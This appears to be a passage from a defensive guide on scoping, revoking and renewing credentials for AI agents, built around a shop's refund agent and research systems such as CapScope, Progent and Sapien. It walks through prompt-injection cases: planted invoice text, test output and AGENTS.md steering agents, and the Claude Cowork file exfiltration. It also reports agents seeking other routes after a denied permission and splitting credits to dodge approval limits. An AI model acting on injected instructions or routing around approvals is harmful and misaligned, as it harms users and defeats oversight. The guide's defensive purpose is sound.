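**Deleting the mapping at the proxy** revokes a wrapped token. The shop removes the entry that connects the agent's placeholder to the payments key, so the proxy has no key to insert and refuses the agent's next request. The shop doesn't have to wait for the payments provider, because the provider never accepted the placeholder. Other tasks have their own placeholders, so they can keep using the same payments key.

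| Method | Longest delay | Calls left to a thief at 10 a second |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry of a 15-minute token | 15 minutes | 9,000 |
| Introspection, with answers kept for 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 600 |
| Revocation list, fetched every 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 300 |
| Introspection on every call | None | 0 |
| Deleting the mapping at the proxy | None | 0 |

The zeros don't include calls already under way, so a long download or an open voice connection may continue unless the proxy also closes it. If the shop runs several copies of the proxy, they must all read the same mapping, or the deletion will take effect at different times. Deleting the mapping works only for references and placeholders, because Tokenizer's ciphertexts have no mapping to delete.

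Deleting a mapping also doesn't disable a storage token that the agent holds in plain text, since the provider accepts that token directly. One reason to wrap even a down-scoped token is that the shop can then cut it off at once.

#### Asking an issuer to revoke

The broker can also ask an issuer to cancel a token early. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a request that contains the token and the client's own credentials. The issuer accepts this request only from the client it issued the token to, so the shop needs the broker to send it.

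A success reply to a revocation request doesn't prove that the token was canceled. The issuer returns the same success code whether it canceled the token or didn't recognize the string it received, on the grounds that an unrecognized token is useless anyway. If a bug makes the broker send the wrong string, the broker will report success while the real token keeps working. An API that checks tokens without contacting the issuer also won't detect the cancellation on its own, and Lodderstedt and colleagues leave it to each company to notify such APIs.

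If an attacker takes over Maya's account, the shop needs to cancel everything issued in her name. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft standard, proposes a single request that a security tool could send to an authorization server to revoke all of a user's tokens and make the user sign in again. This wouldn't revoke a Google storage token, which doesn't name Maya, so the broker would have to find that token in its own records.

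In every case, the shop should first stop the broker from issuing new tokens for the task. Otherwise the harness may detect that its token has failed, request another and continue.

#### What OpenPort requires

Zhu and colleagues make immediate revocation a condition of conforming to OpenPort. When an operator revokes a key or the application registration it belongs to, every address on the gateway must refuse the key at once. This includes the address where an agent gets the list of tools it may use, since an attacker could learn from that list what the application can do.

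The gateway must also record each refusal with a fixed reason code. The record would show the shop that somebody is still trying to use a revoked token, and the code signals the harness to stop instead of retrying. Zhu and colleagues also recommend an emergency switch that cuts off all of an application's keys together.

OpenPort recommends opaque tokens, which the gateway looks up on each request. It allows self-contained tokens if they are short-lived, but requires that they too can be revoked immediately. In practice, the gateway then needs a revocation list or a lookup, which removes much of the benefit of a token it can check on its own.

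Version 0.1.0 passes its tests, which include immediate revocation. But the reference software keeps its keys in memory, so passing them is only weak evidence that revocation would be immediate on a gateway that runs on many machines, where delays are most likely. Tests to check that the gateway records every refusal were still planned.

### Renewing a token during a long task

Short-lived tokens create a problem for long tasks. Suppose Maya asks the agent to check five years of customer A's invoices, and the shop allows three hours for the task. If each token lasts fifteen minutes, the agent needs twelve in a row.

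OAuth clients usually replace expired access tokens by using a *refresh token*, a longer-lived credential that they trade for new ones. The broker should keep the refresh token, because a thief who stole it from the sandbox could get new access tokens for as long as it worked, which would defeat the purpose of making access tokens short-lived. An issuer normally ties a refresh token to the client that received it and makes that client identify itself on each use, so someone who stole the broker's refresh token would also need the broker's own credentials.

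At about 14:12 the harness asks the broker for the next token. The broker checks that the task is still running, that Maya still has the rights involved and that nobody has stopped the agent. It then gets a new token by refresh or by another exchange. Maya's own sign-in token may last only an hour, so the broker may have to refresh that token first.

A program that read its token from an environment variable at startup will keep using that token after a new one is issued, because the harness can't change the environment of a running program. Wrapping avoids this problem because the broker can replace the real token while the program keeps the same placeholder.

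Renewal must not extend the task's original limit. For each new token, the broker should calculate:

**expiry = the earlier of (now + 15 minutes) and the task's deadline**

A token issued at 16:50 would therefore expire at 17:00, not 17:05, and the broker would refuse any later request. Without this rule, a misled agent could keep its access indefinitely by repeatedly asking for another fifteen minutes. Ganesan's design enforces a similar limit through the mandate, and only the person who signed the mandate can replace its end date.

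Some issuers don't let the broker choose such an early expiry. A GitHub installation token issued at 16:50 works until 17:50, and AWS credentials issued at the same time work until at least 17:05. The broker should wrap these credentials so that the proxy can cut them off at 17:00.

The other limits must carry over too. If each renewal reset the task's running total, the agent could refund $600 in three hours instead of $50. The new token should have no rights that the first one lacked. If the agent needs more time at 17:00, Maya can approve a new task.

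## Who decides how narrow the token should be?

However the shop enforces a limit, somebody has to choose it. If the limit is too wide, a misled agent can do a lot of harm without breaking any rule. If it's too narrow, the agent gets stuck and Maya has to finish the job herself. People who keep hearing about stuck agents tend to loosen the limits. *The Agent Access Model* (Silverlock), an access design that Cloudflare published in August 2026, warns that policy owners may grant too much access just to avoid support tickets.

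A person can write rules for the token's scope in advance, a model can predict them from the user's request, a model can revise them during the work, or a person can decide when the agent asks for more access. An attacker has to fool a different person or model in each case, and the consequences of a mistake also differ.

### Task templates

In Silverlock's design, a person writes one template for each kind of task. The shop's template for billing complaints might let the agent read one customer's invoices, refund that customer's charges up to $50 and post a note to the support team's channel. The shop reuses this template for every billing complaint, filling in the customer each time.

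When Maya starts the agent on customer A's complaint, the software works out the task's *capability ceiling*, the most that the agent may do before the task ends. It adds one term to the intersection of the user's, the agent's and the task's rights:

**capability ceiling = template ∩ user's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ resource owner's policy**

The last term lets the data owner overrule the template. If the finance department bars agents from invoices in a legal dispute, the ceiling excludes those invoices even though Maya and the template both allow them. The agent can ask for less than the ceiling, but it can't get more unless somebody authorizes a new task.

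A template's author is unlikely to get the permissions right the first time, so Silverlock adds a review of the activity log. If a permission goes unused across many successful runs, the software proposes removing it. If the same refusal repeatedly coincides with failed work, and the request fits the task's definition and has the data owner's support, the software proposes adding the permission. A person decides because the log can be misleading. An unused permission may be needed in a rare emergency, and an attacker can make a forbidden action look routine by repeating it. Approved changes apply only to future tasks.

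#### Rights that only shrink

During a task, the agent can lose rights but not gain them. Silverlock's *Trust Ratchet* removes rights when the agent touches data that the policy marks as protected. In the main example, an agent fetches a nightly report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary to the finance team. It may also open support cases with an outside vendor. Fetching the report triggers these steps:

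1. The harness keeps the report from the model for the moment.
2. The policy removes access to the processor and the support desk, leaving only the two ledgers and the finance channel.
3. The harness and the network controls stop old work, close the affected connections and confirm the change. If any part fails to confirm it, the agent never gets the report.
4. The harness releases the report to the agent.

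The agent then reads a planted memo in one ledger with an instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries, and the harness blocks the attempt, although the original ceiling allowed support cases. The agent also has little room to hide data in its summary, which has fixed fields for a status and some totals but no free text.

Nobody can restore the lost rights while the task is running. Work that needs them has to start as a new task in a fresh sandbox. If the new task receives any protected data, the restrictions normally apply to it too.

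An attacker has little chance of fooling a template's author, who writes it before the malicious invoice arrives. But the author's mistakes recur in every run. If the template covers the whole `invoices` bucket, every complaint gives an agent access to every customer's invoices. A ratchet with crude categories will also block harmless work. Cloudflare presents the design as a reference architecture and reports no tests of it, so nobody can yet say how often this would happen. Templates suit jobs that repeat, such as refunds, but they don't help with a request that nobody foresaw.

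The ceiling also assumes that the agent works for one person. Silverlock describes an agent in a shared channel, where Alice may see revenue figures and Bob may not. If the agent reads the figures for Alice and then answers Bob, it may leak them. If it uses only what both may see, it becomes less useful to Alice. Silverlock knows of no widely deployed system that fully solves this.

### Predicting rights from the user's request

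A model can also write the rules for a single task. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, describe CapScope, an addition to a coding agent's harness that does this before the agent reads anything an attacker may have written. It works like this:

1. A model receives the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents. It predicts which files the task must read or change and which commands it must run.
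2. Ordinary code checks the prediction, turns it into a ceiling and freezes it.
3. When the main agent gives part of the job to a sub-agent, it proposes rights for that sub-agent. The harness adds any missing rights that the sub-agent's role requires, then drops everything outside the ceiling.
4. The harness checks each tool call against the rights of the agent that made it.

Giving each agent separate rights matters because a policy for the whole task must allow everything any part of the task needs. Suppose a developer asks for a fix to some failing login tests. One sub-agent runs the tests and another edits the code. An attacker has planted an instruction in the test output to put a new signing key in an ordinary source file, which would let the attacker forge logins. A task-wide policy would allow this edit because the fix requires editing source files. Under CapScope, the sub-agent that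 reads the test output can't edit anything.

Bouras and colleagues tested this on five small Python repairs. They planted instructions in five places, including the README file and the test output, and ran every combination three times under four sets of rules:

| Rules | Attacks that succeeded | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| One fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
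| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list barely helped because the planted actions looked like normal development work. Under CapScope, agents still attempted the planted action in 34 of the 75 runs, but the harness stopped most of these attempts. All three successful attacks came through `AGENTS.md`, an instruction file that the agent loads automatically. Injected text can affect how the main agent describes a subtask, and therefore which rights within the ceiling it passes on.

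Only two of CapScope's seven failed repairs came from a ceiling that was too narrow. In both, the model hadn't predicted that the fix would require editing the source code. In two others, the sub-agent that ran the tests found the right fix, but the main agent didn't pass it to the sub-agent that could make it. The last three had passing tests but ran out of time. Delay was the larger problem, and agents caused part of it by repeating actions the harness had refused. The test used one model and five tiny bugs, so it is weak evidence of how often a predicted ceiling would be wrong on a big job.

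An attacker could try to fool the predicting model through file names, an attack the test didn't cover. The shop's more obvious weak point would be customer A's complaint, which it can't trust the way it trusts Maya's own words. If the harness pasted the complaint into her request, customer A's text would help determine the policy.

Models also make mistakes without an attacker. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), a model that wrote access rules in a single attempt made errors in 62.5% of the rules that forbid an action. Of the policies that depended on ownership, 60% lacked the necessary condition. Without it, "the assigned nurse" can become any nurse, and "customer A's invoices" could likewise become everyone's invoices. Such a rule has valid syntax, so the shop would find the error only by testing, for example by requesting customer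 B's invoice.

A token that is too narrow is safer than one that is too broad, but it stops legitimate work. When *ActGov* (2026) applied model-written policies to unfamiliar kinds of tasks, no attack succeeded, but the policies became severely restrictive.

### Rules that a model revises during the task

Maya may ask for a refund of the double charge without knowing which charge it is. A simple list of rights fixed in advance must then allow refunds of either all of customer A's charges or none of them. Progent, which Bouras and colleagues consider the closest design to their own, lets a model revise the rules as the agent gathers more information.

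Each Progent rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. A model writes the initial rules from the user's request. After each tool call, a model decides whether the rules may need to change, without seeing the call's result. If they may, it reads the result and proposes new rules. That result could contain an injection, so a separate program compares the proposal with the current rules. It looks for any call that the new rules would allow and the current ones forbid:

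- If there is no such call, the change only narrows the agent's rights, and it takes effect immediately.
- If there is one, the change expands the agent's rights and needs approval.

For example, changing "refund any of customer A's charges" to "refund charge `ch_A1107`" narrows the rules, while adding one of customer B's charges expands them. The comparison uses an SMT solver, a program that can cover all possible arguments instead of trying examples. An injection therefore can't widen the rules without approval, but it could still narrow them in a way that stops the task.

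Progent's developers tested it on AgentDojo, whose simulated tasks include banking, travel and office work. With GPT-4o as the model, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defense and 1.0% with Progent, while the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks. Progent was set to approve every expansion, to imitate a careless user. The initial rules accounted for most of the reduction, since they cut the rate to 2.5% even with revisions turned off. Only 6% of revisions were expansions, so a person would have had few requests to answer.

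Progent did less well in later tests. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. All 60 tasks in its own benchmark do, and they take about twice as many steps and offer 33 tools on average, compared with 20 in AgentDojo. Progent still kept successful attacks below 2%, but GPT-4o completed only 7% of the tasks with it, compared with 53% without it. Li and colleagues found that Progent set permissions inaccurately when there were many tools, and that the errors built up until it blocked almost everything useful. They appear to have tested an earlier version, so the current one may do better.

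AgentDojo is also a fairly easy test of security. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Sapien* that a plain list of permitted tools for each task blocks 83% to 87% of its attacks, because those attacks need a tool that the user's task doesn't. When they designed attacks that misused the task's own tools, such lists stopped only 22.5% to 35%.

The solver can't detect that the initial rules were too generous. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules. It recommends that a separate model, isolated from the agent, evaluate each revision. Expansions still depend on whoever approves them, and one wrong approval can undo the protection for the rest of the task.

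### Asking for more after a refusal

In *step-up authorization*, the agent starts with few rights and requests another when a service refuses a call. A person then approves or rejects the request. This way, nobody has to predict every right the agent will need. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* suggests that the agent first explore with limited access, then look for a plan that works within its current rights, and only then ask for more.

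Here the attacker has to fool the person. The attacker could write in Customer A's invoice that the agent needs to export all customer records to confirm the double charge. Maya would then receive a plausible request from a program she uses every day. If she approves it, the damage could extend to every customer.

She may also stop reading the requests. Silverlock compares constant approvals to Windows User Account Control, which asked for confirmation so often that people ignored it. In the interviews and survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), some software practitioners had given up reviewing what the agent showed them because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. The paper concludes that repeated approvals may reflect habit or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. The shop therefore shouldn't take fifty approvals from Maya as evidence that it can safely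 grant a permission automatically.

Agents also often look for another route after a person denies permission, so the proxy has to enforce Maya's refusals too.

Fewer and clearer requests make approval more useful. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* recommends letting one approval cover all the calls that carry out the same decision, and having each request explain what the extra access permits and whether a less intrusive option exists. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) examines whether the resulting effect is exactly what the person approved.

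Silverlock sets a firmer boundary by allowing approvals during a task only for risky actions already inside the ceiling. The shop's template could permit refunds of up to $200 but hold anything over $50 until Maya approves that charge and amount. Exporting all customer records would be outside the ceiling, so the request would never reach Maya, who might approve it by reflex. Likewise, if an MCP server responds to a call by asking for a broader scope, the agent can get that scope only if the task's ceiling already includes it.

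### Why a $50 limit doesn't belong in a scope

An OAuth scope is a fixed string, so the payments provider would need a different string for every combination of limits. To let an agent refund customer A up to $50, the provider might define `refunds.customer-a.max50`. With 10,000 customers and five possible maximum amounts, the shop would need 50,000 strings, and three currencies would raise this to 150,000. The provider would have to add more whenever a customer joined.

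A rule that compares values, like the proxy's refund policy, avoids this. To lower the limit, the shop would change one number in the rule and leave the scope alone.

Each limit belongs wherever the necessary information is available:

| Limit | Where to enforce it |
|---|---|
| Which service, and what kind of action | The token's audience and scope |
| Which customer, charge and amount | A rule at the proxy, with values set for the task |
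| How much the agent has refunded, and what it has read | The proxy's record of earlier calls |
| Whether customer A deserves the refund | Maya's judgment |

If a provider can check finer limits itself, as Google does with file names, the shop should use those too, because they still apply when a call bypasses the proxy.

### Calls that are harmful only together

Suppose the agent may read customer A's invoices and may also post questions to a courier's website. Each action is fine alone, but a misled agent could read the invoices and then post their contents. A *stateless* rule depends only on the current request, so it must either allow posts to the courier or block them all. A *stateful* rule can also depend on the agent's earlier actions, so it can block posts only after the agent has read an invoice. The Trust Ratchet is one way to do this.

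AWS's Dogwood is a language for such rules. It extends Cedar, and AWS's AgentCore service, which companies use to run agents, supports it. The shop's rule might look like this:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"PostToCourier",
  resource
) when temporal {
  formerly within 24h
    AgentCore::Action::"ReadInvoice"::response{ eventResource: resource }
};
```

When the agent tries to post, AgentCore checks the session's history for a completed `ReadInvoice` in the past 24 hours and refuses the post if it finds one. Dogwood can also count events, add up amounts and require an earlier approval. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives the example of a share sale that needs a matching approval within the previous hour.

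The history covers only one session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. If the agent's code could choose the identifier, it could read the invoices in one session and post them in another, where the history would be empty. The harness or the proxy should therefore set the identifier and keep it the same for the whole task. The longest window is 24 hours, so the shop's rule would also fail if the agent waited a day. When the shop adds or changes a temporal rule, AgentCore ends the active sessions because their histories no longer match the rules.

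A running total in Dogwood, like the proxy's refund total, has to count requests before they finish. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes AWS's example, in which three simultaneous $2,000 transfers get past a $5,000 limit that counts only completed transfers.

Stateful rules also have drawbacks. AWS's tools can analyze ordinary Cedar policies mathematically, but not ones with Dogwood's conditions on history. The program that checks requests needs a complete, trustworthy log of earlier events, and longer logs can slow it down. AWS says the open-source interpreter is for testing the language, not production use.

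#### Stateful rules written for one task

A stateful rule can also solve the problem of the unknown charge without letting a model revise anything later. Sapien, the Google system that Tiffany and colleagues built, has a model write rules from the user's request and the tools' documentation alone. The rules can refer to results that don't exist yet. For Maya's request, they might amount to this:

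```
first:  read_invoices, and save the result as "found"
then:   refund, once,
        where charge is listed twice in "found"
        and amount equals the amount of that charge
```

Sapien fills in the values when the agent reads the invoices. Text in an invoice can supply a wrong value, but it can't change the comparison. A misread $4,500 would fail the check because the amount has to match the invoice.

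Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker completely controlled the agent, then checked whether the rules allowed any series of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. Sapien ruled out 93% to 95% of the attacks on AgentDojo. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks with more than 600 tools, it ruled out 65% of attacks with Gemini 3.8 Flash, twice as many as a list of permitted tools did. An agent using Sapien also completed nearly as many tasks as an agent without rules.

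Sapien's rules were sometimes too strict and sometimes too loose. One rule required "London Luxury Hotel" where the database had "London Luxury", so it blocked a legitimate action. Others limited which folder the agent could write to but not which file. Most of the remaining attacks changed the content of something the agent was supposed to produce, such as a report, and a rule about tools and amounts can't check that content.

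Writing the rules took 43 to 100 seconds per task on AgentDojo, depending on the model. That is a long wait for a refund that takes a couple of minutes, so a template suits such routine work better.

Sapien checks tool calls, so it has the same problem with scripts as a harness does, and Tiffany and colleagues turned off Toolathlon's tool for running Python. A team whose agent calls APIs from scripts can't disable script execution, so the team would have to apply rules like these at the proxy.

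## What can still go wrong when the agent never holds the key?

A wrapped token can keep the payments key out of the sandbox, and one vendor's test supports this. But it can't stop a misled agent from making calls that the rules allow. The shop still has to store the real key somewhere, and an attacker may break in there.

### Corvic's test of its own vault

In September 2026, Kenney and colleagues at Corvic tested the company's vault, which adds credentials to agents' requests. For each outside service, the vault keeps a *connector*, a record of the service's address, the secret and the header that should carry the secret. The agent's code gets only the connector's identifier.

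They ran two experiments from inside the sandbox, the first with one connector for FRED, an economic data service, and the second with one for GitHub. They wrote down the expected result of every probe in advance.

Such a test can pass merely because the sandbox has no internet connection and so can't leak a key. Kenney and colleagues therefore included *positive controls*, calls to the connector's own service that should succeed, and *negative controls*, calls to other services that shouldn't receive the key.

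In the second experiment, the test code requested the signed-in account from GitHub without supplying a credential, and GitHub returned the account. The request had no `Authorization` header when the code inspected it, so the vault must have added the key afterward. Echo services sent back no key, and OpenAI's API rejected a call for lack of a credential. Across the two experiments, the code also found no secrets in the sandbox's 20 environment variables or in 12 common locations for credential files, and it couldn't reach the addresses where cloud servers offer their own credentials. All 16 probes, which covered seven categories, gave the expected result.

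The FRED call failed because the vault put the key in the wrong part of the request. Kenney and colleagues scored this failure separately, so it isn't one of the 16. But it weakens the first experiment because, without one successful call, an echo service may return no key simply because the vault never added it to any request. The GitHub experiment doesn't have this problem, though it used two echo services instead of three.

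Sixteen probes can't establish much. Even if they had been a random sample of possible attacks, the failure rate could still be as high as about 17%, at the 95% confidence level. But the vendor chose the probes, and an attacker needs only one attack that works. Kenney and colleagues didn't test redirects, the capture of tokens during an OAuth refresh, an approved service that an attacker has taken over, or DNS rebinding, in which a host name starts pointing to a different address after a check. The probes came from a fixed list, so no one tried to mislead an agent. The researchers consider a prompt injection benchmark the most valuable next step.

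### Which threats the vault removes

Kenney and colleagues' full ratings, which rest on their own judgment, multiply likelihood by impact on scales of 1 to 5:

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| The key goes to the wrong host | 20 | 4 |
| Code finds the key in the sandbox | 20 | 4 |
| A thief reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
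| Logs or error messages leak the key | 16 | 8 |
| Someone misconfigures a connector | 9 | 6 |
| Prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| The connector has too many rights | 20 | 15 |

The first three threats fall to 4 because each depends on the key being somewhere it no longer is. The probes partly support this for the second and third. The last two threats concern what the agent does with the key's rights, and the vault doesn't change those rights.

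The score for prompt injection is the hardest to justify. The paper describes prompt injection as one of the two threats whose scores moved least, but its own numbers show a drop of 13 points, larger than the drops for four other threats. The scores are best read as a rough ranking.

### Twenty-four refunds of $40

*Authorized misuse* is harm done entirely through calls the agent is allowed to make. Suppose customer A has paid the shop $40 a month for two years. The agent reads hidden text in the latest invoice and comes to believe that the shop billed A twice every month. It sends 24 refund requests of $40 each, one for every charge, totaling $960.

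The shop's loss depends on which control it has. Taking them one at a time:

| Control | What the 24 requests pay out |
|---|---|
| A wrapped key that works only at the payments host | $960 |
| A fifteen-minute token tied to a private key | $960 |
| A limit of $50 per refund | $960 |
| Maya's approval for any refund above $50 | $960 |
| Refunds only to customer A | $960 |
| At most ten refunds an hour | $400 in the first hour, $960 by the third |
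| Refunds only for the charge in the complaint | $40 |
| A total of $50 for the task | $40 |
| Maya's approval for every refund | Depends on Maya |

Protection against token theft doesn't help because nobody stole the token. The 24 calls also take only a few seconds. A limit on recipients would stop the agent from paying an accomplice, but here customer A is the permitted recipient. The hourly quota only slows the agent down, which is useful if somebody is watching.

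*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested a similar limit without an attacker. An operator asked a support agent for a $1,200 refund, which the agent should have passed to a person. In one setup, the refund tool had no limit of its own, and the agent paid in 54 of 60 trials. Two setups that divided the work among several agents behaved correctly in 57 and 54 trials, but their refund tool would not have blocked the payment. When each call was capped, nine transactions stayed under the cap but still broke the rule that the agent pass the request to a person.

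An agent can also give money away without making a refund. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a support agent that avoids an approval threshold by issuing several small credits or by upgrading a customer's account. The paper proposes requiring approval for any action that gives away value, whichever tool the agent uses. That would stop the agent from avoiding approval, but Maya would have to review every $5 credit. The shop could instead count credits and upgrades toward the same $50 total as refunds.

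The limit on the total must also apply across sessions and sub-agents. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) prices refunds together however an operator divides them among sessions. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes a store that assigns each part of a budget to one holder at a time, so ten sub-agents can't each spend the same $50. A misled sub-agent can still waste its share, for example by reserving money for a refund it never completes, and legitimate refunds may have to wait. The paper recommends capping each sub-agent's budget and having a person resolve large reservations that get stuck.

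#### Would Maya notice?

Maya's approval is a weak control if every request looks the same. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of its permission prompts. Most of those requests were presumably fine, so the figure doesn't show how many bad ones users approved.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured that directly. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Many of the unsafe requests looked harmless alone. In one example, an agent asks to send a report to an approved auditor, but it built the report from raw data that the user had said not to share. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

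| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's original instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

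More information helped, though the difference between the last two screens is small enough to be chance. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and half of the requests they saw were unsafe. Maya would see unsafe requests far less often and might be less alert. Her screen should at least show that this is the twelfth refund to customer A today, because a $40 request looks reasonable without that fact.

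Hossain and colleagues also used the system behind the last screen as an automatic gate. It tracks which files the agent made from which data, and blocks any action that would break the user's instructions or that it can't assess. With one small open model, unsafe actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs, and completed ordinary tasks only from 104 to 100. But the gate needs a full record of the agent's work. When part of the record was missing, it detected 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86%. A proxy on the network would have such gaps, because it can't see a script copy data between files inside the sandbox.

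### How often injections get past enforced rules

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* treats prompt injection as a problem of authorization as well as malicious text. The shop should assume that some invoices will mislead the agent and ask what they can make it do.

Without enforced rules, an attacker can get the agent to do almost anything it has the rights to do. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) ran 500 attacks on each of four models in each of two agent designs. On average, 90.55% succeeded against agents that chose one step at a time and 79.05% against agents that planned first. Those attacks were carefully made, and newer models can resist attacks much better. Anthropic reports that on a different benchmark, single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, rising to 5–6% when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts.

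Enforced rules also bring the rate down sharply. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) put a policy check in front of every tool call and ran 4,745 attacks from AgentDojo. The benchmark counted 69 successes under one policy and 80 under another, less than 2% in both cases. Most didn't involve a forbidden call getting through:

- In 23 and 40 runs respectively, the agent attempted the attacker's calls and the policy denied them, but AgentDojo counts attempts.
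- In 46 and 36 runs, the agent recommended the attacker's business in its reply to the user, which involves no tool call.
- The second policy also missed three travel bookings, and one more run involved a parser error.

The 51 attacks that got past *ROPE* (2026), another system that checks tool calls, follow a similar pattern. In 23 of them, the harm was in the agent's reply. Another 21 put harmful content in a message to a permitted recipient, such as a phishing link sent to a colleague the user had named. In the other seven, the user had told the agent to take an important value from text the attacker could edit. Maya would make that mistake if she asked the agent to refund "whatever the invoice says".

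These benchmarks may overstate how well the defenses work. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) argues that earlier tests mostly used injections that give the agent a new goal. Its own 90 cases also include injections that tamper with the agent's existing task, for example by changing the rules it uses to make a decision. An invoice might claim that the shop pays double refunds for late complaints. Without a defense, these attacks succeeded more often than attacks that changed the goal. A check on which tools the agent uses can miss them, because the agent still uses the tool it was supposed to use.

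*Beyond Instruction Override* suggests accepting each important argument only from a source with the authority to set it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a related rule, that an agent shouldn't act on its own on an instruction from a retrieved document if the action is consequential. That rule assumes the agent's software can tell which text prompted an action, which is difficult once a model has read it all together. Checking arguments is easier. The proxy can look up charge `ch_A1107` with the payments provider and refuse a refund larger than the charge, whatever amount the invoice shows.

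Rules that cover only payments would also leave the invoices exposed. *NetInjectBench* (2026), which tests agents that manage computer networks, warns that a policy against dangerous changes can fail to block reads of sensitive information. In its tests, a gate that checked both changes and sensitive reads let through no unsafe actions. When safety instructions in the prompt were the only defense, the rate of unsafe actions was still 91.67% for attacks that sought sensitive information.

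### Data leaving through a permitted host

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can reach only a list of approved hosts. The list included Anthropic's API, which the product needs. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, January 2026) describes how the security company PromptArmor used that API to get data out. An attacker plants a file that contains hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. The agent uses that key to upload the user's other files to the approved host, so they arrive in the attacker's account.

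The proxy checked the destination and correctly found it on the list of approved hosts. Anthropic now thinks of such a list as a grant of capabilities, because approving a host approves everything the agent can do there. To fix the problem, it added a proxy inside the virtual machine that reads each request to Anthropic's API and passes only those with the session's own token. Anthropic's servers couldn't make this check because a request from Cowork looks the same as one from any other customer.

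Binding a wrapped token to its host wouldn't have helped, because the attacker supplied a different key. A proxy that only replaces its own placeholder forwards the attacker's key unchanged. If the proxy instead overwrites the authentication header on every request, as Docker's does for some services, the upload goes to the user's own account. The shop is exposed to the same attack through its storage provider, because customer A could open an account there too. Its proxy should refuse any request that uses a credential the broker didn't issue or a bucket the shop doesn't own.

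A proxy can't stop every leak. The agent has to write to customer A, and a misled agent could include another customer's address in the text of that message, which no rule about hosts or recipients would catch. Software can search outgoing text for card numbers and other recognizable data, but an agent can rephrase what it has read. Limiting what the agent can read is more dependable. If the storage token covers only customer A's folder, the agent can't use it to read other customers' invoices and then reveal them.

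Such leaks are also hard to find later. Anthropic notes that after injected text has steered an agent into sending data out, the log contains only a successful, authorized API call. Isolation can make leaks even harder to find, because a company's usual monitoring software can't observe activity inside the virtual machine. Cowork exports event logs that administrators can read afterward, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

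### When an attacker breaks into the broker or the proxy

An attacker who takes over the system that stores the keys doesn't need to mislead an agent. This happened in October to LiteLLM, which makes a widely used gateway between programs and AI models. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) gives the company's account.

LiteLLM ran an experimental platform whose agents proposed code changes on GitHub. On May 27, somebody accidentally published the platform's master key in a public repository. The company noticed, removed the file and listed the key for revocation, but never revoked it. On October 10, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and took the GitHub token stored there. The agents only needed to propose changes, but the token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization and nobody had restricted its permissions.

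The attacker used the token to steal more credentials, including those of two engineers. The attacker then used the owner's rights to switch off the protections on the repository that controls releases, started a release with one stolen token, and approved it with another. On October 21, LiteLLM's own release system published a version of the gateway that stole its users' credentials.

*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the poisoned version was available for about two hours and that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of its release, the attacker was trying out stolen Amazon credentials. By October 26, no affected organization had publicly confirmed a breach.

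Wrapped tokens in the agents' sandboxes would have changed nothing, because the attacker took the real token from the platform. A narrower credential would have helped a great deal. If the platform had used a GitHub App that could only propose changes, an intruder could have kept requesting new tokens, but none could have switched off the release protections. Revoking the master key in May would have closed this route.

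Earlier in the year, the gateway itself had a serious flaw in the code that checks callers' keys. Someone with no valid key could read the gateway's database and gain access to the credentials it manages, according to *CVE-2026-42208*, an entry in OSV's public database of software flaws. Clark (2026), in a post for the security company Sysdig also titled *CVE-2026-42208*, reports an attempt to exploit the flaw 36 hours after the warning appeared in GitHub's public database. The attacker immediately targeted the stored keys for AI providers. Sysdig saw no sign that the attacker used any stolen key, but advised operators of exposed gateways to replace all their stored keys.

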